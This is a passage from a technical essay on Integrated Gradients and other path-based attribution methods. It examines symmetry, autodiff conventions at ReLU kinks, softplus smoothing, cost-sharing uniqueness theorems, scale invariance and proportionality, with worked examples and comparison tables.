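The last row means that with the 2017 class of functions, taken literally, IG itself does not preserve symmetry, because the required "identical attributions" have to exist. Both pairs of critics avoid this by narrowing the test. Lerma and Lucas test each path only on functions that are differentiable along almost all of it, so they test the S-shaped curve on max but not the diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restrict their results for networks with kinks to combinations of function, baseline and input for which IG exists. Exempting the diagonal from max does not change which path preserves symmetry, since every path is still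 tested on polynomials and only the diagonal passes for all of them.

### What software returns at a tie

A program that computes IG will still output numbers for max. Deep learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation and uses a fixed value wherever an operation has a kink. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that TensorFlow, PyTorch and Jax all set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. Any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically reasonable, because the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

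This convention makes the attributions depend on how someone has written the function. One can write the maximum as

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

x₁ − x₂ is always zero on the diagonal, so the software computes a derivative of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. It then gives x₂ all the credit for the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The mirrored formula, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, describes the same function but gives all the credit to x₁.

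Bertoin and colleagues point out a rewriting that can produce any derivative at all. The expression

ReLU(z) + s · (ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) + z)

equals ReLU(z) for every number s, because the bracket is always zero. Yet with the usual convention, the software computes s as its derivative at z = 0. With s = 5 in the first formula for max, x₁ gets a credit of 5 and x₂ gets −4. They also list the identity |z| = ReLU(2z) − z. If a program uses it for |x₁ − x₂|, the software gives −1 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), although the output stays at zero the whole way.

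The reason, according to *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020), is that automatic differentiation acts on programs, not functions. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) compares two PyTorch programs that compute the maximum of four numbers and differ only in how they express ReLU. Their outputs are mathematically equal, but PyTorch can return a nonzero derivative for their difference.

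Sundararajan and colleagues argue that path methods satisfy implementation invariance because the derivatives of a function do not depend on how a network computes it. That is true wherever the derivatives exist. At a tie, where they do not exist, IG as computed in practice can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected DeepLift for this same fault.

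With tied variables, max(x₁, x₂) has an exact tie along the whole straight line at any numerical precision, because x₁ − x₂ is exactly zero there. Exact ties are much rarer when they depend on a network's weights. Bertoin and colleagues recall a theorem that the value chosen for ReLU's derivative at zero affects the computed derivatives only for a negligible set of weights. Rounding makes the problem more common in practice. In their training experiments on a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, the choice mattered for all random weight settings at 16-bit precision, 40 percent at 32 bits and none at 64 bits.

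### Smoothing out the kink

Another remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that approaches it as a parameter α grows:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(αz)) / α.

Softplus has slope 1/2 at zero for every α. Replacing ReLU with softplus turns both formulas for max into the same smooth symmetric function, ln(e^(αx₁) + e^(αx₂)) / α, and IG gives each variable 1/2.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG's attributions for the softplus version of a network converge to its attributions for the original as α grows, if almost all of the straight path lies where the network is well behaved. This condition fails for max between tied points, so their result does not apply. The softplus attributions still converge to 1/2 each, and one could define IG there by this limit.

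However, the limit can also depend on how the network computes the function. Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ is another formula for max. With softplus, the inner function has a slope of 1/2 at zero and a value of ln 2/α instead of 0, and at that value the outer function has a slope of 2/3. The two slopes multiply to 1/3, so x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3, however large α is.

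| Formula for max(x₁, x₂) | Credit with ReLU (slope 0 at zero) | Credit with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2) + ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

A remedy that works for every formula is to smooth the function itself. Replace F(x) with the average of F over small random shifts of x, drawn from the same bell curve for each variable. This average depends only on the outputs of F, so two networks that compute the same function get the same result. It is also smooth, and symmetric whenever F is. IG then gives tied variables equal credit, however small the shifts are. (This remedy and the example with two ReLUs are not from the papers, but both follow from the definitions.)

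Smoothing determines the attributions at the tie but does not make them stable near it. For max with baseline (0, 0), IG gives x₁ all the credit at the input (1, 0.99) and x₂ all of it at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues show the same effect with |x₁ − x₂|. This function equals 0.01 at both (1, 1.01) and (1, 0.99), but IG gives x₁ a credit of −1 at the first input and 1 at the second. They also prove that such jumps cannot occur if the function's partial derivatives are Lipschitz continuous. Each attribution then changes by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change in the input. Softplus versions of max meet this condition, but the multiple grows with α, so the attributions for a close approximation to max still change sharply near the tie.

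### An example with twice the credit available

Overlooking the kink can lead to published mistakes. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) illustrate the importance of symmetry with min(x, y) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They compare the straight line with the two-leg path through (1, 0), which gives y all the credit, and write that only the straight line "will return 1 for both variables".

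It cannot do so, because the minimum rises from 0 to 1 and completeness requires the credits to add up to 1, not 2. The partial derivatives of min do not exist anywhere on the straight line. Software that computes min as x − ReLU(x − y) gives 1 to x and 0 to y, and the mirrored formula, y − ReLU(y − x), gives the reverse. Smoothing min symmetrically gives each variable 1/2.

Here too, a path other than the straight line treats x and y equally. On the S-shaped curve, y is smaller in the first half and x is smaller in the second, so each gets 1/2 without any smoothing.

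Wang and colleagues conclude from the 2017 theorem that a competing method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), violates symmetry because its path is not straight. AGI follows the bent path of a search for an adversarial example, an input altered just enough to change the model's prediction. But bent paths can preserve symmetry, and the theorem does not cover AGI because its path depends on the model, as Guided IG's does. Showing that AGI violates symmetry would require a model in which it gives two tied symmetric variables unequal credit.

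### From cost sharing to neural networks

The choice of functions also affects the first step of the 2017 argument, the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues did not prove this claim themselves. They relied on Friedman's theorem, reasoning that cost sharing is mathematically the same problem as attribution from a baseline of zero.

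Lundstrom and colleagues object that the two problems differ in ways that matter to the theorem. Friedman's cost functions are smooth, are zero when nobody demands anything, and never fall when a demand rises. Nobody's share may be negative. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone paths. (Friedman in fact needs only a weaker form of linearity, in which the shares for a sum of two costs are the sums of the separate shares.)

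A neural network's output may fall as an input rises, and completeness can then force some attributions to be negative, so the ban on negative attributions has to be dropped. But Friedman's theorem relies on that ban. Without it, methods whose paths turn back satisfy all the axioms on the list.

For example, let F = x₁·x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1/2, 1), and let the path overshoot in x₁:

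(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (1/2, 1).

On the first leg, x₂ is 0, so F stays at 0 and x₁ gets no credit. On the second, x₂ rises to 1 while x₁ stays at 1, so x₂ gets a credit of 1. On the last, x₁ falls by 1/2 while x₂ stays at 1, so x₁ gets −1/2. The attributions (−1/2, 1) add up to 1/2, as completeness requires.

No average of monotone paths can produce this result. On a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1), neither variable falls and the partial derivatives of x₁·x₂ are never negative, so each variable's credit is zero or positive. Any average of these credits is also zero or positive. Yet a method that uses the overshooting path satisfies linearity, completeness, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, as all path methods do. Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample uses the same function with the input (1, 0) and a path through (0, 1) and (1, 1). It gives x₁ a credit of 1 and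 x₂ a credit of −1, although x₂ ends where it began.

Friedman's theorem concerns only monotone paths, so it would not support a version of the claim in which "path methods" includes paths that turn back. Such paths also conflict with the statement by Sundararajan and colleagues, in their 2017 argument, that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this holds for monotone paths but not for all others. Take F = x₁·(1 − x₂) with the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 0) and again the path through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Only x₁ differs between the endpoints, and F rises from 0 to 1. But x₁ changes only while x₂ is 1, where F stays at 0, so x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ gets none, which violates sensitivity.

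Lundstrom and colleagues found the same misuse of cost-sharing results in two uniqueness claims from 2020. One of the claims includes affine scale invariance as an extra axiom, but this does not exclude paths that turn back. Their counterexample is a path that goes once around the unit square from (0, 0) and then along the diagonal to (1, 1), and is rescaled for any other pair of points. The attribution method based on this path satisfies every axiom on the longer list, but for x₁·x₂² it gives −2/3 to x₁ and 5/3 to x₂.

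### Non-decreasing positivity

To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the function never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no variable may receive a negative attribution. Negative attributions remain possible for functions that fall along some such path.

Non-decreasing positivity excludes the overshooting path, which gives x₁ a credit of −1/2 even though x₁·x₂ never decreases as the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1). It also excludes the path with two mirrored loops, which can give x₁ negative credit for x₁²·x₂. With this axiom added, Friedman's conclusion holds for smooth models and any fixed baseline: a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of attributions along monotone paths.

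The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never decreases as any input increases. Such a function exists because the slopes of a smooth model have a lower bound on a bounded range of inputs. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and by linearity, subtracting the attributions for the added function gives the attributions for the original model.

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the function F = x₁·x₂ − x₁ falls as x₁ rises, unless x₂ is 1. Adding x₁ to F gives x₁·x₂, which never falls as either input rises. By Friedman's theorem, the attributions for x₁·x₂ therefore come from an average of monotone paths and have the form (a, 1 − a), with a between 0 and 1. For the added function x₁, the dummy axiom gives x₂ an attribution of 0, and completeness gives x₁ an attribution of 1. Subtracting (1, 0) from (a, 1 − a) leaves (a − 1, 1 − a) for F, and the same average of paths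 gives this result when applied to F directly.

For networks with ReLU and max, Lundstrom and colleagues obtain the same result under two further conditions: the attributions must exist, and almost every path in the average must spend negligible time on the kinks. IG averages over a single path, the straight line from baseline to input. Their theorem does not apply to max when its arguments are tied at both endpoints, because that whole line then lies on the kink.

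They left open what happens without the new axiom, but conjectured that the original four axioms might characterise averages of paths that may turn back, provided the paths' length is limited. Without such a limit, an average may not exist. For x₁·x₂, each circuit of the unit square moves one unit of credit from one variable to the other, and the direction of the circuit determines which variable gains. Suppose an average includes paths with 2, 4, 8, 16 and more circuits, in alternating directions, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The paths then alternately add and subtract one unit of a variable's credit, so the total does not converge.

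Even with non-decreasing positivity, the axioms imply only that a method is an average of monotone paths, not that it uses a single path, which is what the 2017 paper's wording suggests. The Shapley-Shubik method, the power path, serial cost sharing and the rule that always moves x₁ first all satisfy the axioms.

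## Second point of dispute: what must be assumed besides symmetry

The power path and the other monotone counterexamples to Theorem 1 bend only between points where the variables are not tied, because symmetry places no constraint on the path there. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out these counterexamples by adding another axiom, affine scale invariance. In Theorem 8, they prove that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that preserves symmetry and is affine scale invariant, which is the closest true version of the 2017 claim. How much of that claim this saves depends on the reasons for adding the axiom and for allowing a method only one path.

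### Independence of units

Affine scale invariance means that attributions do not change when a variable's units or zero point change. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand partly from temperature, which is 50 °F in the baseline and 68 °F in the input. In Celsius, these values are 10 and 20. A Celsius version of the model converts the temperature to Fahrenheit and then applies the original model, so its predictions are the same. The axiom requires every variable, including temperature, to receive the same attribution in both versions.

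IG meets this requirement. The temperature covers a distance of 18 in Fahrenheit and 10 in Celsius, but the output changes 1.8 times as much per degree Celsius, so the product of the two, which is temperature's credit, is the same. The other variables keep their credit because a straight line stays straight when an axis is stretched or shifted, so it passes through the same states in the same order. The power path, however, takes a different route when the unit changes, because its exponent is the square of the distance, which is 324 in Fahrenheit and 100 in Celsius.

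Sun and Sundararajan argued for the axiom in 2011 on the grounds that the choice of unit or reference point is often arbitrary. Basketball statisticians can record shooting accuracy from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, and advertisers can count costs per thousand or per million views. Some quantities, such as the Reynolds number of a fluid, have no natural unit or reference point. Sundararajan also co-wrote the 2017 paper that contains Theorem 1, but the theorem leaves the axiom out.

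### From untied to tied

The 2017 proof worked for the input (1, 1) but not for (1, 3). Scale invariance reduces the second case to the first. The proof of Theorem 8 runs as follows for a baseline p and an input q.

1. A variable with the same value in p and q stays where it is on a monotone path. It earns nothing, as under IG.
2. If only one variable changes, completeness gives it the whole change in output, again as under IG.
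3. If several variables change, measure each one from its baseline value, in units of the distance it has to cover: uᵢ = (xᵢ − pᵢ)/(qᵢ − pᵢ). Each of them now runs from 0 to 1, and by affine scale invariance the attributions stay the same.
4. The changing variables are now all tied, so by the theorem for tied variables they remain equal along the whole path.
5. Converted back to the original units, this path is xᵢ = pᵢ + u·(qᵢ − pᵢ), with the same u for every variable. That is the straight line, so the attributions are IG's.

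Step 3 can make a symmetric model asymmetric. For example, with demands of 1 and 3, the cost (x₁ + x₂)² becomes (u₁ + 3u₂)². The argument still holds, because symmetric functions are used only to determine the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a path method must then use that path for every model. Along the diagonal, the two credits are ∫ 8t dt = 4 and ∫ 24t dt = 12, which are IG's shares. The argument does not apply to Guided IG, because Guided IG chooses its path to suit the model instead of using the same path for every model.

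Step 3 also relies on a detail of the axiom. If a variable has to fall, the distance qᵢ − pᵢ is negative, and the rescaling reverses the direction of its axis, as when a diver records depth instead of height. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow such reversals, but Sun and Sundararajan's version of the axiom covers only positive factors, and the theorem is false under that version. One counterexample, which is in neither paper, is a rule that first moves all the variables that have to rise, keeping them at the same fraction of their distances, and then does the same for those that have to fall. Tied variables move together, and no positive change of unit affects the route. Yet for x₁·x₂ from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the rule gives 1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, while IG gives 1/2 and −1/2. With a black baseline no pixel has to fall, so for most images the choice between the two versions makes no difference.

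The uniqueness claim also requires monotonicity. For two variables, the path with two mirrored loops, stretched to fit every pair of points, satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance but gives different attributions from IG on x₁²·x₂.

### What happens to the counterexamples

In the earlier example, F = x₁·x₂ has baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2). Measuring x₂ in a unit half as large doubles its value from 1/2 to 1 and changes the model to x₁·x₂/2, which gives the same output as before. The two variables now have equal values and the model is still symmetric in them, so every symmetry-preserving method must give each variable 1/4, half of the total.

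| Path rule | Credits with x₂ = 1/2 | Credits with x₂ = 1, in the smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Lerma and Lucas | 11/48 and 13/48 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Power path | 0.4 and 0.1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Serial cost sharing | 3/8 and 1/8 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Only IG gives the same answer in both columns. The rule that bends only between (1, 0) and (2, 1) and between their mirror images gives different credits when just the zero point of x₁ changes. Measuring x₁ from 1 moves the end points to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The rule draws a straight line between those points, so the credits for the product change from 0 and 2 to 1/2 and 3/2.

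Scale invariance cannot replace symmetry, however. Any template path stretched to fit every pair of points satisfies the axiom, because it has the same shape in all units. The template (t, t²) is one example, but it divides x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) unequally, giving 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn observe that the converse also holds, since a scale-invariant path method uses one shape for every pair of points between which all the variables change. In cost sharing, Friedman proves a general result of this kind, that scale-invariant paths generate all the scale-invariant methods.

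The scale invariance axiom requires a method to use the same path shape for every pair of points, and symmetry makes that shape a straight line.

### When the inputs already share a unit

The case for the axiom is very strong when the inputs are of different kinds. In one of Sun and Sundararajan's examples, an advertiser's spending is the number of clicks multiplied by the cost per click. Suppose a new campaign gets 100 clicks at $2 each, so spending rises from zero to $200. Serial cost sharing raises both variables from zero at the same speed. If the price is in dollars, it stops rising at 2, when there have been only 2 clicks, and clicks end up with $198 of the credit and the price with $2. If the price is in cents, clicks stop first, at 100, and get $50 of the credit, while the price gets $150. An explanation that depends so heavily on the choice between dollars and cents would be hard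 for an advertiser to accept. IG gives $100 to each variable in both cases.

Software may store pixel brightness from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, but it normally changes the scale for all pixels at once. For images, one could therefore require only that attributions stay the same under a common change of unit and zero point. This weaker axiom does not single out IG. On the power path, a common change of unit multiplies all the exponents by the same factor, which changes the speed along the path but not its route. The serial path also keeps its route. Lerma and Lucas's rule, however, fails the weaker axiom. If both values in the example above double, to 2 and 1, the attributions change from 11/48 and 13/48 to 10/48 and 14/48.

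A shared unit also provides information that a path rule cannot use if it satisfies the full axiom. Under affine scale invariance and symmetry, a pixel that brightens from 0 to 0.01 has to change in proportion to one that brightens from 0 to 1. Serial cost sharing protects people with small demands, which requires comparing the sizes of demands. That comparison makes sense for two households that draw water from the same well, but not for clicks and dollars. Friedman and Moulin find that no method satisfying additivity and the dummy axiom can satisfy both scale invariance and their cap on cost shares for goods of the same kind.

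A method can combine scale invariance with protection for small users if it gives up additivity. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) studies the Moulin-Shenker rule, a version of serial cost sharing whose path depends on the cost function. The rule increases each person's quantity at a speed that keeps all bills growing at the same rate, until that person's demand is met. Because the speeds adjust to the costs, recording a demand in kilos or in tons does not change the shares. Like Guided IG, the rule is not additive, so the shares for the sum of two cost functions need not equal the sums of the separate shares.

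Defenders of the full axiom can reply that even pixels do not always keep a common unit. Many image classifiers standardise each colour channel separately, subtracting one number and dividing by another, which is often 0.229 for red and 0.224 for green. For the product of a red value and a green value that both rise from 0 to 1, the serial path splits the credit equally if it runs through the raw values, but gives 49 percent to red and 51 percent to green if it runs through the standardised ones. IG splits the credit equally in both cases. The difference is slight here, but it would be larger for a satellite image that combines visible light with surface temperature.

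Someone who prefers the serial path could settle the matter by always using raw brightness, which is a workable convention and a natural one for photographs. So when inputs share a unit, affine scale invariance is more a convenience than a requirement of fairness, and the case for IG's uniqueness is much weaker than it is for inputs of different kinds.

### Scales that are not linear

The argument from units also raises a problem for IG. If the choice of measurement scale should not affect the credit, it is not obvious why this should apply only to scales that differ by a factor and a zero point. Engineers record loudness in decibels, which are logarithmic, and ordinary image files store brightness on a scale that is not proportional to the amount of light.

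Consider a box with a square base, whose volume is the side squared times the height. Let both go from 0 to 1. IG gives 2/3 of the volume to the side and 1/3 to the height. Now describe the same box by the area of its base. The volume is the area times the height, and IG gives 1/2 to each. (The example is not from the literature discussed here, but it takes only the formula for monomials.)

Economists call this stronger demand ordinality. According to Koster, Sprumont argued in 1997 that cost shares should not change under any increasing transformation of the scales, linear or not. Among well-known scale-invariant rules, the Moulin-Shenker rule and the Shapley-Shubik method meet this demand, but Aumann-Shapley, which is IG, does not.

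A defender of IG therefore has to explain what is special about linear changes. One possible answer is that converting Fahrenheit to Celsius keeps the same quantity, whereas replacing a side with an area changes the quantity. This is plausible for the box but less so for pixels, where the number in the file and the amount of light are two ways to record the same brightness.

### One path or an average of many

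Theorem 8 also assumes that the method follows a single path, whereas the Shapley-Shubik method averages the credits from many paths. It uses one path for each order in which the variables could switch, one at a time, from their baseline values to their input values. With n variables there are n! such paths, each made of n straight segments.

This is why IG and Shapley-Shubik disagree about min(x₁, x₂) from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Shapley-Shubik averages over the two orders in which the variables can move. Whichever moves second gets the whole rise of 1, so each variable gets 1/2 on average, while IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues found it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

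*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applies the general method, which it calls Baseline Shapley, to the same function at the input (5, 1). It reports credits of 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, and interprets the negative credit as the effect of x₂ lowering the minimum. These figures are a mistake, since each variable gets 1/2 under the paper's own definition.

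The average over all orders preserves symmetry, because for every order in which x₁ comes before x₂ there is another with the two swapped. It is also affine scale invariant, and even ordinal, because it uses the function's values only at points where each variable is at its baseline or input value. It also satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. The axioms of Theorem 8 therefore do not determine a unique method without the single-path assumption.

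Nor is Shapley-Shubik the only alternative. Sun and Sundararajan describe a way to pass from it to IG: cut each variable's journey into m equal steps and average over all the orders in which the steps can occur. With m = 1 this is the Shapley-Shubik method. As m grows, most of the zigzag paths run close to the diagonal, and for well-behaved functions the credits tend to IG's. For x₁²·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a short calculation gives x₁ the credit

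A₁ = (4m − 1)/(6m),

which is 1/2 for m = 1, 7/12 for m = 2 and 0.65 for m = 10, and which approaches IG's 2/3. Every value of m yields a method that preserves symmetry and is affine scale invariant.

Sun and Sundararajan prove that IG and Shapley-Shubik agree on a function for all baselines and inputs exactly when it is the sum of a multilinear and an additive function, such as x₁·x₂ + x₁³. For other functions, the two methods can differ widely. If one variable appears as a factor 100 times in a product and another appears once, Shapley-Shubik divides the credit equally between them, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive.

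### What a single path saves

Sundararajan and colleagues object to averaging mainly because it takes too much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables, which can be ordered in too many ways to evaluate them all. Sampling a few orders reduces the computation, but each order still takes 10,000 calls to the network, compared with 20 to 300 for IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise turn to single paths because they are the kind of average that takes the least computation.

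For large images this is a good practical reason. But it does not favour the straight line over other single paths, because the power path and the serial path need about as many calls as IG. The objection is also weaker when there are few inputs. The exact Shapley-Shubik credits depend only on the function's values at the 2ⁿ combinations of baseline and input values. Sundararajan and Najmi's test case, a model of diabetes progression, has ten variables and thus 1,024 combinations, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. They point out that IG cannot be used on models built from decision trees, because such models have no useful gradient.

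Averaging over paths can also take much less computation than Shapley-Shubik. With two variables, one can average the credits from the path (t, t²) and its mirror image (t², t). This method preserves symmetry, is affine scale invariant and takes twice as much computation as IG. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), the first path gives x₁ a credit of 1/2 and the second gives it 4/5, so the average is 0.65, compared with 2/3 under IG. With n variables, the method needs n paths, with a different variable lagging behind the others in each. That takes a lot of computation for 10,000 pixels but very little for the ten variables of the diabetes model.

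A second objection concerns the inputs that each method feeds to the network. Shapley-Shubik uses images in which some pixels are black and the rest have their final values. These may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that this could distort the attributions. IG uses dimmed copies of the photograph, which look more natural. The worry is reasonable, but it applies only to methods that switch pixels abruptly, not to all methods that average over paths. Neither the two mirrored curves nor the serial path switches pixels abruptly.

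### Proportionality in place of a single path

The proportionality axiom can replace the single-path assumption. It requires that, when the baseline is zero and the function depends only on the sum of the variables, each variable's credit be proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. IG divides it into 180 and 36, the required ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley-Shubik divides it into 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1.

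Sundararajan and Najmi state that IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality. They also find that Baseline Shapley is the only method if demand monotonicity replaces proportionality. Lundstrom and colleagues objected that the proof borrows cost-sharing results in the same faulty way as the 2017 paper. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later repaired the result for IG by adding non-decreasing positivity. In their Theorem 9, IG is the only attribution method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and proportionality. The theorem does not assume a single path or symmetry.

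| Property | IG | Serial cost sharing | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows a single path | Yes | Yes | No |
| Survives a linear change of one variable's scale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Survives a non-linear change of scale | No | No | Yes |
| Proportionality | Yes | No | No |
| Demand monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |

Proportionality is much more contentious than symmetry. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls it desirable in computer vision. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who use it, admit that at first glance it makes more sense for dividing the return on a joint investment than for explaining a model. Assuming proportionality also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since "the same credit per unit" is the principle that separates Aumann-Shapley pricing from serial cost sharing.

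Another argument for the straight line concerns a network's hidden layers. One can describe their activations in any rotated coordinate system, including one with an axis that points directly from the baseline to the activation. If that axis must always receive all the credit, the straight line is the only option left, even when averages of monotone paths are allowed. The case for this requirement is weak for inputs such as pixels or incomes, which come with their own coordinates.
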